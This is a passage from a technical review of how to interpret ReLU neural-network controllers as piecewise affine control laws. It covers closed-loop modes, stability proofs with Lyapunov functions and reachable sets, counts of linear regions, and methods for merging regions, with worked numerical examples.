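Contributions depend on where zero is, so moving the origin of the position scale changes the position's contribution and the offset without changing the force. The sign of a contribution also does not always show whether increasing the variable raises or lowers the output. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives the example of the model x1 − x2 at the input (1, −1), where both variables contribute +1, although increasing x1 raises the output and increasing x2 lowers it.

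Some methods try to avoid the problems of a single gradient by averaging. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gains along a straight line from a baseline to the current input, then multiplies each average by the change in that variable. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example with two inputs in the same region, where the law is 3x1 + x2. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are (10, 6) at the input (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The higher score moves from x1 to x2, although the law is the same, because part of the line from the baseline passes through another region. They prove that a set of scores with one per input variable cannot, in general, both stay constant within each region and contain enough information to recover the output.

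An engineer can avoid this choice by reporting the gains, the offset and the current state together. The gains give the predicted effect of a small change or a sensor error, and the contributions show which terms add up to the current input.

### Nearby states with different gains

The control input of a ReLU network is continuous, but its gains change abruptly. In the two-unit controller, u is −0.99 at x = 0.99 and −1 at x = 1.01, and the gain changes from −1 to 0 between these points. The explanation therefore changes from "responds one for one" to "does not respond", although the control input changes by only 0.01.

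With several variables, two neighbouring laws must agree everywhere on their shared boundary aᵀx = b, so the gains for each control input can differ only by a multiple of a. Both laws therefore respond in the same way to movement along the boundary and can differ only in their response to movement across it. In the two-input controller, for example, the gains for u1 change from (0.252, −0.952) in the first law to (0, 0) in the second, and the boundary between them is the line 0.252x1 − 0.952x2 = 0.

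An exact gain can mislead when a controller's slope changes over very short intervals. Suppose the controller's graph is a sawtooth that starts at u = 0 when x = 0, with slopes alternating between +1 and −3 over intervals of 0.01. The average slope is −1, and u is always within 0.02 of −x. In practice the controller pushes x back towards zero, but its exact gain has the wrong sign at half of all states. An approximate line fitted over a wider range would describe this controller better, so OpenBox's advantage over LIME depends on the size of the change the reader wants to predict. Lee and colleagues start from earlier findings that the derivatives of deep networks are unstable, so the problem is not limited to invented examples.

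### Variables that move together

Reading one gain at a time assumes that the other variables stay fixed, but they usually change as the system moves. In the original cart law, u = −2p − 3v, the −2p term suggests that the controller pulls the cart back whenever it is to the right of the mark. But one of the cart's natural motions decays as e^(−t), with v = −p throughout, so u = −2p + 3p = p. The force points away from the mark the whole time, because the cart is already returning and the controller is braking it.

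This also affects what a network can learn. If every training example had v = −p, the laws u = 4p + 3v and u = −2p − 3v would fit the data equally well, since both reduce to u = p, even though their position gains are +4 and −2. The data determine only the response to the combined movement, so the individual gains depend on chance and the details of training.

Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025) argue in *eXplainable AI for data driven control* that controllers need a different kind of explanation from a list of sensitivities. They linearise the system around the behaviour they want to explain, then use inverse optimal control to find the quadratic cost that this behaviour would minimise. In one test, a predictive controller balanced a simulated pendulum using a cost with separate weights for angle θ and speed ω. The cost they recovered near the upright position was 11.7θ² + 36.4θω +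 28.3ω². This is almost exactly the square of 3.42θ + 5.32ω, so the controller behaves as if it were designed to keep that one combination of angle and speed small. When they forced the recovered cost to weight the two variables separately, it matched the pendulum's movements less well.

The recovered cost function can differ from the one the engineer chose. In another test, the engineer's cost function gave two state variables weights of 0.3 and 0.1. With a ten-step prediction horizon, the method recovered similar weights, 0.265 and 0.112. With a five-step horizon, it recovered 0.014 and 0.041, which reverses their order. Porcari and colleagues interpret the second result as an accurate summary of how the short-horizon controller behaves over the full 30-step simulation. They tested the method only on predictive controllers, whose true cost functions they knew, not on neural networks.

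## What the closed-loop modes show about behaviour over time

An affine law gives the control input at one moment, while a mode gives the next state. For a linear plant, the mode in region i is

x(k+1) = M_i x(k) + B d_i, where M_i = A + BK_i,

which holds for as long as the state stays in region i.

### Reading one mode

An equilibrium of a mode is a state x* that the mode maps to itself, so it satisfies (I − M_i) x* = B d_i, where I is the identity matrix. This equation has exactly one solution unless 1 is an eigenvalue of M_i. The eigenvalues describe how the state's deviation from x* changes over time. An eigenvalue of 0.5 halves the deviation along its eigenvector at every step, and an eigenvalue of −0.5 halves it and reverses its sign. A complex pair makes the state spiral. The deviation shrinks to zero if every eigenvalue has magnitude below one.

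All of this assumes that the state stays in the region, but x* may lie outside it. In that case the plant cannot rest at x*, because a different law applies there. The state moves towards x* only until it leaves the region. For example, when the two-unit controller drives the plant x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + u(k), the mode for x > 1 is 0.5x − 1, whose equilibrium is −2. A state that starts at 10 moves to 4 and then to 1, where the middle law takes over. It continues to −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125, and settles at 0 without reaching −2.

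In the original loop, where the plant's state grows by a fifth at every step without control, the three equilibria are −5, 0 and 5, each in its own region. The middle mode has eigenvalue 0.2 and the outer modes have 1.2, so the state settles at 0 and moves away from −5 and 5. Checking the equilibria and eigenvalues of each mode is a routine way to find the boundary at x = 5.

Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, apply the same test to every region of a network. They accept an equilibrium only if it is the unique solution and lies in the interior of its region, and they call it stable if all eigenvalues of that region's matrix have magnitude below one. The interior condition matters because small displacements from a boundary point can follow two or more modes.

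### Which region comes next

A state x moves from region i to region j if x lies in region i and M_i x + B d_i lies in region j. Both conditions are lists of linear inequalities, so a linear program can determine whether any such state exists. This is the same calculation used to join the tables of two layers. Drawing an arrow from i to j for every possible move gives a transition graph.

In the three-region loop, the middle region has an arrow only to itself. Each outer region has one arrow to itself and one to the middle. An engineer can see from the arrows that the plant never moves directly from one outer region to the other, and that it stays in the middle once it gets there.

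The right-hand region's arrow to itself covers both x = 4, which reaches the middle region after several steps, and x = 6, which never does. Splitting the region at x = 5 separates the two cases. States above 5 lead only to states above 5, while states between 1 and 5 move away from 5 until they enter the middle region. Even if the graph has arrows from region i to region j and from j to k, there may be no trajectory from i through j to k, because the states that arrive in j from i may not be the ones that go on to k.

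Graphs also become large. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out that many existing stability methods need the one-step transitions between every pair of modes, which makes the optimisation problems very large for deep networks. For the random network with 12,787 regions, these methods would have to consider over 163 million pairs.

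### The five-region controller in closed loop

García Soto and Prabhakar connect their two-input controller to the following plant, where all the values on the right are from step k:

- x1(k+1) = −0.17x1 + 0.17x2 + 0.2u1 + 0.32u2
- x2(k+1) = 0.41x1 + 0.71x2 + 0.66u1 − 0.5u2

The coefficients of x1 and x2 form the matrix A, and those of u1 and u2 form B.

They report that every mode has a matrix norm below 1, but do not list the modes or the norms. Substituting the five laws gives the values below, with the regions in the same order as in the earlier table. The norm here is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector.

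| Region | M_i | Norm | Eigenvalues | Possible next regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right-hand cone, below x2 = 0.265x1 | [0.185, 0.060; 0.100, −0.044] | 0.213 | 0.209, −0.068 | 2, 3 |
| 2: right-hand cone, above x2 = 0.265x1 | [0.135, 0.251; −0.066, 0.584] | 0.636 | 0.544, 0.175 | 2, 3 |
| 3: upper cone | [0.023, 0.363; 0.109, 0.409] | 0.555 | 0.493, −0.061 | 2, 3 |
| 4: lower cone | [0.062, −0.062; 0.632, 0.488] | 0.799 | 0.351, 0.199 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
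| 5: left-hand cone | [−0.17, 0.17; 0.41, 0.71] | 0.822 | 0.783, −0.243 | 1, 2, 4 |

All five norms are below 1 and there are no offsets, so every step shortens the state to at most 0.822 of its previous length, whichever region it is in. This proves that the system is stable under any order of switching, including orders that never occur.

The proof gives little information about the controller. The largest norm in the proof comes from region 5, where the controller outputs zero and the mode is A. The plant is therefore stable without control, and a controller that always output zero would pass the same test with the same bound.

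No arrow leads into region 5, so a state that starts there leaves at the first step and never returns. States in regions 1, 2 and 3 move only to regions 2 and 3. They stay in region 2 for at most a few steps and all end up in region 3, where they line up with the eigenvector (1, 1.30) and shrink by a factor of 0.493 per step.

A state can also stay in region 4 permanently. If x1 is less than 0.456|x2|, the state remains in the lower cone, lines up with (1, −4.62) and shrinks by a factor of 0.351 per step. If x1 is larger, the state leaves and eventually reaches region 3.

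Without control, the state still shrinks in the long run, but only to 0.783 of its size at each step. At that rate, it takes about 19 steps to shrink a hundredfold, compared with about seven in region 3 and four or five in region 4. The controller makes the state shrink faster, but the norm bound of 0.822 does not show this.

### Stable modes in an unstable loop

It is tempting to check the eigenvalues of each mode and conclude that the whole loop is stable if every mode is. A controller with a single hidden unit is enough to show that this is wrong. Take the plant

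x(k+1) = [−0.3, 1; −0.95, 0] x(k) + [−1.5; 0.05] u(k)

with the controller u = max(0, x1). Where x1 is negative, the controller is off and the mode matrix is [−0.3, 1; −0.95, 0]. Its eigenvalues are complex, with magnitude 0.975. Where x1 is positive, the mode matrix is [−1.8, 1; −0.9, 0], and its eigenvalues have magnitude 0.949. Both modes are stable, but a state that starts at (1, 0.262) moves as follows.

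| Step | State | Control input | Length of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.262) | 1 | 1.03 |
| 1 | (−1.538, −0.900) | 0 | 1.78 |
| 2 | (−0.439, 1.461) | 0 | 1.53 |
| 3 | (1.593, 0.417) | 1.593 | 1.65 |

After three steps the state points in almost exactly the same direction and is 1.59 times as long. Neither mode has an offset, so a longer state in the same direction repeats the same cycle at a larger scale. After 30 steps the state is about 105 times its original length.

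If one mode keeps applying, eigenvalues below one guarantee that the state eventually shrinks, but it can grow first. Here the first step lengthens the state by 72 per cent. Before the state can spiral in to zero, it crosses into the other region, whose mode returns it to the right-hand side while it is still longer than it was at the start. The norms of the two matrices are both above one (1.14 and 2.21), so the test that worked for the five-region controller is inconclusive here.

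The plant is stable with no control and would also be stable with u = x1 everywhere. It becomes unstable only because the controller switches between the two laws at x1 = 0. To find the problem, an engineer has to multiply the mode matrices in the order the state visits them. The product for one cycle has an eigenvalue of 1.593. Vincent and Schwager's equilibrium test does not cover the origin either, because the origin lies on the boundary between the regions.

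Multiplying out every possible sequence soon becomes impractical because r modes allow up to r^T sequences of length T. There is probably no efficient method that works in every case. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) cites a result that deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even for a network with one neuron.

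### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function lets an engineer prove stability without following trajectories. It assigns a number V(x) to every state, like an energy. V must be zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If such a V exists around the equilibrium, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. The norm test is the simplest case, with V equal to the length of the state. The one-unit loop has no Lyapunov function, because some trajectories start arbitrarily close to the origin and move away, and V would have to keep falling along them.

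The requirements on the value of V matter as much as the requirement that V decrease. Detailleur and colleagues illustrate this with the unstable system x(k+1) = 2x(k) and the function V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5. When the state moves from 0.1 to 0.2, V falls from 3.18 to 3.14, because V has a peak at the origin instead of a minimum and so decreases as the state moves away from the equilibrium. An optimisation that checks only for a decrease over a limited range would accept this V, so existing versions of their method need a further step to rule out such cases.

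Chen and colleagues search for V by alternating between a learner and a verifier. The learner computes a quadratic V that decreases at a finite set of sample states. The verifier then solves a mixed-integer program to find the state where V rises the most, using one binary variable per hidden unit to record whether that unit is active. If V rises there, that state joins the samples and the learner runs again.

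They tested this on the plant x(k+1) = [1.1, 1.1; 0, 1.1] x(k) + [1; 0.5] u(k). The controller was a ReLU network with three hidden layers of ten units, trained on 650 samples from a predictive controller. In a small box around the origin a single mode applies, and its eigenvalues have magnitude 0.54. This establishes stability near the origin but not how far it extends. After ten rounds, which took about ten seconds of solver time, the method found

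V(x) = 0.142x1² + 0.056x1x2 + 0.787x2².

V decreases throughout a large part of the region where the original predictive controller works. The state could still leave that part while V is falling, so Chen and colleagues certify only the states inside the largest ellipse of constant V that fits within that part. Both eigenvalues of the uncontrolled plant are 1.1, so in this case the proof shows that the controller stabilises a plant whose state would otherwise grow.

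The Lyapunov function V proves that the closed loop is stable but does not explain how. Chen and colleagues also found a more flexible V, a quadratic function of the current and next states together, which proves stability over a larger set of states for the same controller. Since both functions prove stability, the coefficients of either one reflect the chosen form of V as well as the controller. The verifier handles the activation patterns inside the solver and does not produce a table of regions, so an engineer could obtain a complete proof without reading any of the affine laws.

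Some stability proofs do explain why the controller works. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) starts from a predictive controller known to stabilise a linear plant and treats the network's deviation from it as a disturbance. If the largest deviation is below a threshold, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the origin. If the deviation also changes slowly enough near the origin, the state converges to the origin itself. Mixed-integer programs compute both the largest deviation and its rate of change exactly. A network that meets these conditions works because it closely copies a controller whose design the engineer already understands. However, Fabiani and Goulart note that a network can fail these conditions and still behave well.

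A failed search for V is also inconclusive. Vincent and Schwager cite very small piecewise affine systems that are known to be stable, but for which several Lyapunov methods find no valid function.

### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis follows whole sets of states instead of single trajectories. It can work forward from a set of initial states to find every state the plant could occupy after a given number of steps, or backward from a target set to find every state that leads into it. For an affine mode, both calculations turn polyhedra into polyhedra, so the analysis can compute these sets exactly for a piecewise affine loop.

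The backward calculation gives a region of attraction, the set of states from which the plant converges to an equilibrium. In the three-region loop, the middle region is a suitable starting set because no state leaves it. One step back, the right-hand boundary satisfies 1.2x − 1 = 1, so it moves from 1 to 1.67. It moves to 2.22 after two steps and 4.35 after ten. It approaches 5 but never reaches it, so any finite number of steps gives only part of the true region of attraction.

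Vincent and Schwager carry out this procedure for networks with several variables. They chain T copies of the network into a larger ReLU network that computes T steps at once. In one example, a network with two layers of 20 units imitates an oscillator and has 248 regions, while ten chained copies have 33,946. The network is invertible, so the set of states leading into a connected target is also connected. The algorithm could therefore search outward from one region and visit only 2,735 of them, which took one minute instead of 16. They also analysed a loop with roughly 100,000 regions, in which a network steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images.

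Reachable sets can be easier to interpret than a Lyapunov function because they are made of actual states. Vincent and Schwager trained a network to imitate a pendulum with limited torque, then computed the states from which some choice of torque could keep it within an allowed range forever. The pendulum was not allowed to pass through the hanging position. The resulting 958 polyhedra form three separate regions, each with a physical meaning. In the middle region, the motor is strong enough to stop the pendulum from falling all the way down. In each outer region, the motor can keep the pendulum on one side of the hanging position but cannot swing it back upright. The calculation took ten hours, and a picture like this is practical only for two or three variables.

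More recent work often uses approximate sets because they are faster to compute. In *Reachability analysis for piecewise affine systems with neural network-based controllers*, Teichrib and Schulze Darup (2024) consider plants that are piecewise affine, so both the plant and the controller switch. They use mixed-integer linear programming to compute sets that are guaranteed to contain every reachable state, and possibly others. If these enlarged sets respect the limits on states and inputs and eventually fit inside a small set around the origin that the state cannot leave, the real trajectories do too. Unlike the method of Fabiani and Goulart, this does not require a known stabilising controller for comparison. The analysis shows where every trajectory ends up, but the reason depends on all the modes that the solver considered.

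### When the plant is nonlinear

When the plant is nonlinear, the control law in each region is still affine, but the closed-loop mode is not. Vincent and Schwager's pendulum has a one-kilogram mass on a one-metre rod. At an angle θ from upright, its angular acceleration is 9.81 sin θ + u. Suppose one region of a controller covers all the angles of interest and applies u = −5θ − 5ω, where ω is the angular speed. An affine mode can have at most one isolated equilibrium, but this system has three, because 9.81 sin θ = 5θ is satisfied at upright and at about 107 degrees to either side. The upright position is unstable because gravity is stronger than the controller at small angles, so the pendulum comes to rest leaning at about 107 degrees. Neither this angle nor the number of equilibria is obvious from the gains.

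A nonlinear plant makes the other calculations harder too. The eigenvalues come from linearising the plant, so they describe only small movements around an equilibrium. The plant also turns a polyhedron of states into a shape with curved sides, so linear programs can no longer determine the transitions exactly.

A common solution is to replace the plant with a piecewise affine model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark on verifying a Lyapunov function for a neural controller of a two-dimensional quadrotor. Its designers replaced the quadrotor's dynamics with a shallow ReLU network, so the only nonlinearity left is the ReLU. In *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis*, Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) construct the controller and a Lyapunov function V together for plants in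 this form. They write V as the difference of two convex piecewise affine functions, the same decomposition that Karg and Lucia used for control laws. A suitable restriction on the coefficients makes V zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, so the search only has to make it decrease. In both cases the proof applies to the model, and carries over to the real plant only if the engineer also accounts for the modelling error.

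Other methods keep the original equations. Detailleur and colleagues allow polynomial plants and describe each ReLU, with input sum z and output y, exactly by the polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. Yarbrough and colleagues allow any continuously differentiable plant. Their V is a ReLU network, so its slope is constant in each region. To prove that V decreases in a region, Hyperlyve only has to bound a fixed weighted sum of the plant's rates of change over one polyhedron. It checks that V is positive by evaluating it at the corners of the regions. If either check fails, the states where it fails become new training data for V. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that verifying a V of this kind is co-NP-complete, so the run time may grow exponentially in the worst case.

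The method certified an inverted pendulum with a neural controller in 11 seconds, using a V with 37 regions. A two-joint robot arm, with four state variables and a controller with four layers of 64 units, took 53 minutes and 3,010 regions. None of the three competing tools certified the arm. The regions belong to V, not to the tanh controller. An engineer can use them to see where V falls and how steeply, but they contain no gains that would explain how the controller moves the arm.

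## Which regions matter: counts, visits and merging

A stability proof must cover every region, but nobody can read thousands of affine laws, so a reader has to choose which ones to examine. The choice depends on how many regions there are, which ones the plant visits, and how much the control input would change if neighbouring regions shared a law.

### Maximum and typical counts

For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, Robinson and colleagues quote an upper bound of O(n^(dL)) on the number of regions. With four inputs and two layers of 64 units, n^(dL) is 64^8, or about 280 trillion, ignoring the constant factor. They also quote a lower bound on the maximum over all choices of weights. For this network it is about a trillion, again ignoring the constant, so some weights do produce an enormous number of regions.

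Networks in practice have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied networks with random weights, as they are before training. If a network has N units, and N is at least d, the average number of regions per unit volume of a large cube is at most (TN)^d / d!, where the constant T depends on the spread of the biases and the steepness of the units' sums. The formula does not contain the number of layers, so arranging the same units in more layers does not multiply the regions. Over the whole input space, Hanin and Rolnick expect at most about N^d / d! regions. For the network above, that is 128^4 / 24, or 11 million instead of 280 trillion.

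A unit can add many regions only by switching on and off many times across the input space. Its weighted input has to rise and fall repeatedly, crossing the unit's threshold on each swing. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* describes such a network, in which 3n + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2^n teeth. Adding a little random noise to the weights and biases greatly reduces the number of pieces.

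In principle, these averages could fail to hold after training, because nothing guarantees that T stays small. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. It dipped slightly and recovered, but never grew exponentially. It also stayed close to its starting value when they trained networks to memorise random labels, a task where extra regions would help.

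A typical count can still mean far too many regions to read, because the number of inputs, d, is in the exponent. With eight inputs and 128 units, N^d / d! gives 1.8 trillion regions over the whole input space. The LunarLander network also has eight inputs and 128 units, but it had only 734 regions in Yarbrough and colleagues' box of inputs.

The networks of Wei and colleagues are easier to check because they have one hidden layer. With two inputs, 64 flat boundaries divide the plane into exactly 2,081 regions for nearly all choices of weights. Wei and colleagues found 742 of these regions, or about 36%, in the box from −1 to 1. With five inputs, they found 2.1 million of the 8.3 million regions in the box, or about 25%.

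### Regions along a policy's path

A policy spends most of its time in a small part of the state space. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) tested whether training divides this part more finely, as might be expected, since smaller regions would let the policy make finer adjustments there. If it did, a reader could find the important states by looking for small regions.

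The experiments covered 18 policy architectures with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers. The tasks were the simulated locomotion problems HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer. Each training run used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million time steps and was repeated with five random seeds.

Cohan and colleagues counted regions by joining successive states with straight lines and finding every boundary the lines cross, calling each crossing a transition. They divided the number of transitions by the number of hidden units and the length of the path to get a density that can be compared across networks of different sizes. They measured this density along several kinds of path, with HalfCheetah as their main example.

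| Path | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| The finished policy's path, held fixed | Density rose gradually by about 50% |
| The path of the policy at each stage of training | Density started high, then fell as the paths grew longer |
| Paths produced by random actions | Density fell very slightly |
| Random straight lines through the origin | Transitions per unit stayed roughly constant |

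By the end of training, the densities on the first three kinds of path were in the same range. The regions along the finished policy's path are somewhat finer than before training, but those along paths of random actions are about as fine, so small regions are not a useful sign that a policy visits a state often. Cohan and colleagues conclude that training mostly adjusts the function the policy already computes along its path, without making it much more complex.

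The 50% rise was similar across the architectures, although deeper networks had slightly denser regions. By contrast, the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that shallow networks had slightly more regions in some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments. Both differences are small compared with the exponential growth that the theoretical maximum allows.

Cohan and colleagues also tested a second algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which produced very different densities early in training but a similar pattern later. Density also rose gradually on LunarLander, which does not involve a repetitive gait. Networks trained to imitate a finished policy had lower densities, which did not generally rise. The way a policy learns may therefore affect its regions as much as the task does. The study reports only the average density along each path, so a short stretch of very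 fine regions, such as when a foot lands, could go unnoticed.

### A new law at almost every step

Wabartha and Pineau asked how often a policy reuses a law. Their figure of around 950 different laws in 1,000 steps comes from a SAC policy on Cheetah run, another simulated running task. The policy rarely reused one, even though running repeats the same movements. They call this policy small, but the baseline in their appendix has two hidden layers of 1,024 units each.

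This figure is not comparable with those of Cohan and colleagues, who count every boundary crossing, including repeat crossings and those that happen between time steps. Suppose the state of the two-unit controller jumps from 2 to −2, back to 2 and again to −2. Under Wabartha and Pineau's method, the controller uses two laws, u = −1 and u = 1. Under Cohan and colleagues' method, the path has six transitions and passes through three regions, because each of the three jumps crosses the middle region without landing in it.

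Wabartha and Pineau also measured smaller SAC networks, with one to three layers of 2 to 256 units. Those that reached an average return (total reward) of 700 used at least 200 laws per run, or about five steps per law. Networks that used fewer than 100 laws barely exceeded a return of 600, while larger networks reached about 800. In a separate test with a penalty on large weights, a network with a single layer of four units averaged only 4 to 10 laws, but its return was about 400. Shrinking an ordinary network enough to make its laws readable therefore made it a worse controller.

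Hyperlyve (2026) lists every region in a box, and *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts regions along straight line segments. Neither count follows a running controller's path, so neither measures how often the controller uses each law. The figure of 950 also does not measure how much the laws differ, since two of them may have almost the same gains.

### Four ways to rank a region

An engineer could rank regions by their volume, by how often the plant visits them, by how much the control input would change if a neighbouring region's control law replaced theirs, or by whether that replacement would be dangerous. These rankings can disagree completely, as a small example shows.

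Add a third unit to the two-unit controller so that it pushes harder when x is large:

h3 = max(0, x − 4.5), u = 1 − h1 + h2 − 4h3.

The plant is again x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), and x must stay between −4 and 6. For x above 4.5, the law is now u = 17 − 4x, which brings x below 4.5 in one step. Suppose the engineer has a log of 10,000 steps in which a rare disturbance pushed x above 4.5 three times.

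| Region | Law | Length | Steps in the log | Largest change in u | Share of states that become unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −1 | u = 1 | 3 | 300 | 3 | none |
| −1 to 1 | u = −x | 2 | 9,400 | 2 | none |
| 1 to 4.5 | u = −1 | 3.5 | 297 | 3.5 | none |
| 4.5 to 6 | u = 17 − 4x | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | two-thirds |

The last two columns show the effect of replacing each region's law with a neighbour's. Where a region has two neighbours, the table uses the one whose law changes u less.

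The top region is the smallest and the least visited, but it comes first in the other two rankings. If the controller applied u = −1 there, every state above 5 would keep growing, as in the original loop, and pass the limit. The middle region is the most visited. Applying either neighbour's law there would change u by at most 2 and keep x within its limits, but x would never settle at zero.

An engineer who can read only two of these laws should read u = −x, which describes normal operation, and u = 17 − 4x, which prevents the failure, even though ranking the regions by volume would select the other two.

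Volume is also hard to measure when there are many inputs, and it may not be relevant. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that random sampling becomes exponentially less efficient at finding small regions as the number of inputs grows. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) argues that the states a trained policy can reach form a low-dimensional set, although it analyzes networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs. If this also holds for ReLU networks, a large region can contain almost no states that occur in practice.

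An engineer can easily count visits by running the controller and recording the activation patterns. When the distribution of inputs is known, *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) offers an alternative that goes through the network layer by layer and keeps the patterns that are likely given those already kept. Both approaches tend to miss rare regions. If the plant enters the top region at 3 in 10,000 steps, and visits are independent, a log of 1,000 steps has a 74% chance of missing it.

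To rank regions by the change in control input, the engineer has to choose between the largest change and the average over the log. If the states are evenly spread within each region, replacing the middle law changes u by 0.94 per logged step and replacing the top law changes it by 0.0009, so the average again puts the top region last. The safety ranking is the hardest to calculate because it depends on the plant. It requires simulations or reachable sets, and it can change if the engineer moves the limits or finds a new disturbance.

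### How two neighbouring laws differ

Robinson and colleagues give an example of a network with more regions than it seems to need. They trained it to predict the motion of a damped pendulum, so it models a plant rather than a controller. It has two inputs, angle and angular speed, and two hidden layers with 15 and 5 units. It has 116 regions, well below the 211 that twenty straight lines can produce.

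The pendulum's acceleration is a curved function of the angle but a linear function of the speed, so a good piecewise affine model needs only parallel strips, each covering a range of angles. Many of the network's boundaries line up to follow the curve. But the network also has many small regions between closely spaced boundaries, which Robinson and colleagues call highly redundant because they barely affect the shape of the output. These regions still add work to stability analysis, which may have to check transitions between all 13,456 ordered pairs of the 116 regions. Robinson and colleagues suggest merging redundant boundaries or training similar units to become identical, but they do not test either idea.

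An engineer deciding whether two regions can share a law needs to know how far apart their laws are. Suppose neighbouring regions differ only in whether one unit is active. In both regions the unit's sum is z(x) = aᵀx + g. Let c be the vector of the effects of the unit's output on each control input through the later layers. Switching the unit on adds c z(x) to the control input, so the gain matrix changes by caᵀ and the offset by cg. As with any two neighbouring laws, each row of the gain change is a multiple of aᵀ, so caᵀ has rank one. The closed-form law in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives the same result, since switching on one unit changes one diagonal entry from 0 to 1.

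In the two-input controller of García Soto and Prabhakar, for example, the second control input is u2 = 0.602x1 + 0.602x2 in the upper cone. In the neighbouring part of the right-hand cone, above the line x2 = 0.265x1, it is u2 = 0.952x1 + 0.252x2. The first control input is zero in both regions. The two laws for u2 differ by 0.35(x1 − x2), which is the first hidden unit's weighted sum, 0.7(x1 − x2), multiplied by the unit's weight of 0.5 on u2.

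If one region uses the other's law, the error is c z(x), which is zero on the shared boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from it. Because z is affine, the error over a bounded region is largest at a vertex, so the engineer needs to check only the vertices.

Suppose both state variables stay between −1 and 1. The right-hand cone is then limited to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0.265) and (1, 1), where the upper cone's law gives errors of 0, 0.257 and 0. The upper cone is limited to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), where the right-hand cone's law gives errors of 0, 0 and 0.7. If one law has to serve both regions, the upper cone's law is the better choice because its largest error is smaller. In higher dimensions, where a region may have too many corners to list, two linear programs per control input find the largest error.

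### Merging without changing the controller

Merging regions is exact if their laws are identical. ReLU networks sometimes have such regions, for example when every unit in one layer is inactive, so the output is constant whatever the other units do. But Hanin and Rolnick prove that for nearly all weights, most activation regions have different gains from their neighbours. Exact merging therefore cannot shorten the list of regions much for a typical trained network.

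Explicit MPC offers more opportunities to merge regions. Its regions depend on which constraints are active over the whole prediction horizon, but the controller applies only the first input of the plan. Regions whose plans differ only in later steps can therefore share a control law. *Explicit model predictive control accuracy analysis* (2015) cites a 2004 paper on optimal complexity reduction, so work on reducing the number of regions goes back at least that far.

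Another method is clipping, the subject of a 2012 paper cited in *Accelerating MPC by online detection of state space sets* (2020). For example, the original two-unit controller can be described as u = −x, clipped to stay between −1 and 1. This gives the reader one law and one clipping rule to understand instead of three regions, and does not change the control input at any state.

*Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) questions the use of activation patterns and groups them by path. A path passes through one unit in each layer, and its region contains the inputs for which all those units are active. Two layers of ten units have 100 paths but up to about a million patterns. The path regions overlap, so finding the control law at one state requires adding up the contributions of every active path. Grouping by path therefore shortens the list of regions but doesn't make the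 law at any one state easier to read.

### Merging laws that are only similar

Approximate merging can reduce the number of laws much further. Aletheia, a toolkit by Sudjianto and colleagues, computes a law for each activation pattern in the training data, as OpenBox does. It ranks the regions by the number of examples they contain and tests each law on data from outside its region to check whether the law would work there.

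In tests on prediction problems rather than controllers, most regions were tiny. A network trained on about 7,900 credit records had 7,423 regions that contained at least one record. In 98.2% of these regions, every record had the same outcome, so the records could not show what separates good borrowers from bad ones there. For a network trained on house prices, 52.9% of the regions contained only one house.

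Their merging algorithm works as follows.

1. Find the centre of the training examples in each region, and link the region to those with the nearest centres.
2. Group linked regions whose gains and offsets are similar.
3. Add any group with too few examples, for instance fewer than 30, to the nearest large group.
4. Fit a new linear model to the training examples in each group.

The table compares the original and merged models. The region counts come from one network per problem, and the other figures are averages over 100 runs. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so higher is better. For squared error, lower is better.

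| Problem | Regions before | Laws after | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy wave (squared error) | 64 | 10.3 | 0.0486 | 0.0721 |
| Two rings of points (AUC) | 530 | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 |
| House prices (squared error) | 155 | 4.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 |
| Credit records (AUC) | 7,423 | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 |

Merging helped on the credit records, where a single linear model was often enough, and did the most damage on the wave, where the network has to learn the curve itself. In a case study on home loans, a network with two layers of five units had 62 regions. Merging reduced them to three laws and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. The largest group contains 85% of the loans, and its most important variables are the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Among the loans most likely to default, the most important variable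 is whether the borrower has already missed payments, and a loan officer could check both findings against experience.

These laws are easier to read, but they do not describe the original network. The algorithm fits them to the recorded outcomes, not to the network's outputs, so a better test score shows that the data support a simpler model, not that the network used it. In the home-loan study, Sudjianto and colleagues still use the original network to assign each loan to a group, then look up that group's new law in a table, so the switching rule is as complicated as before.

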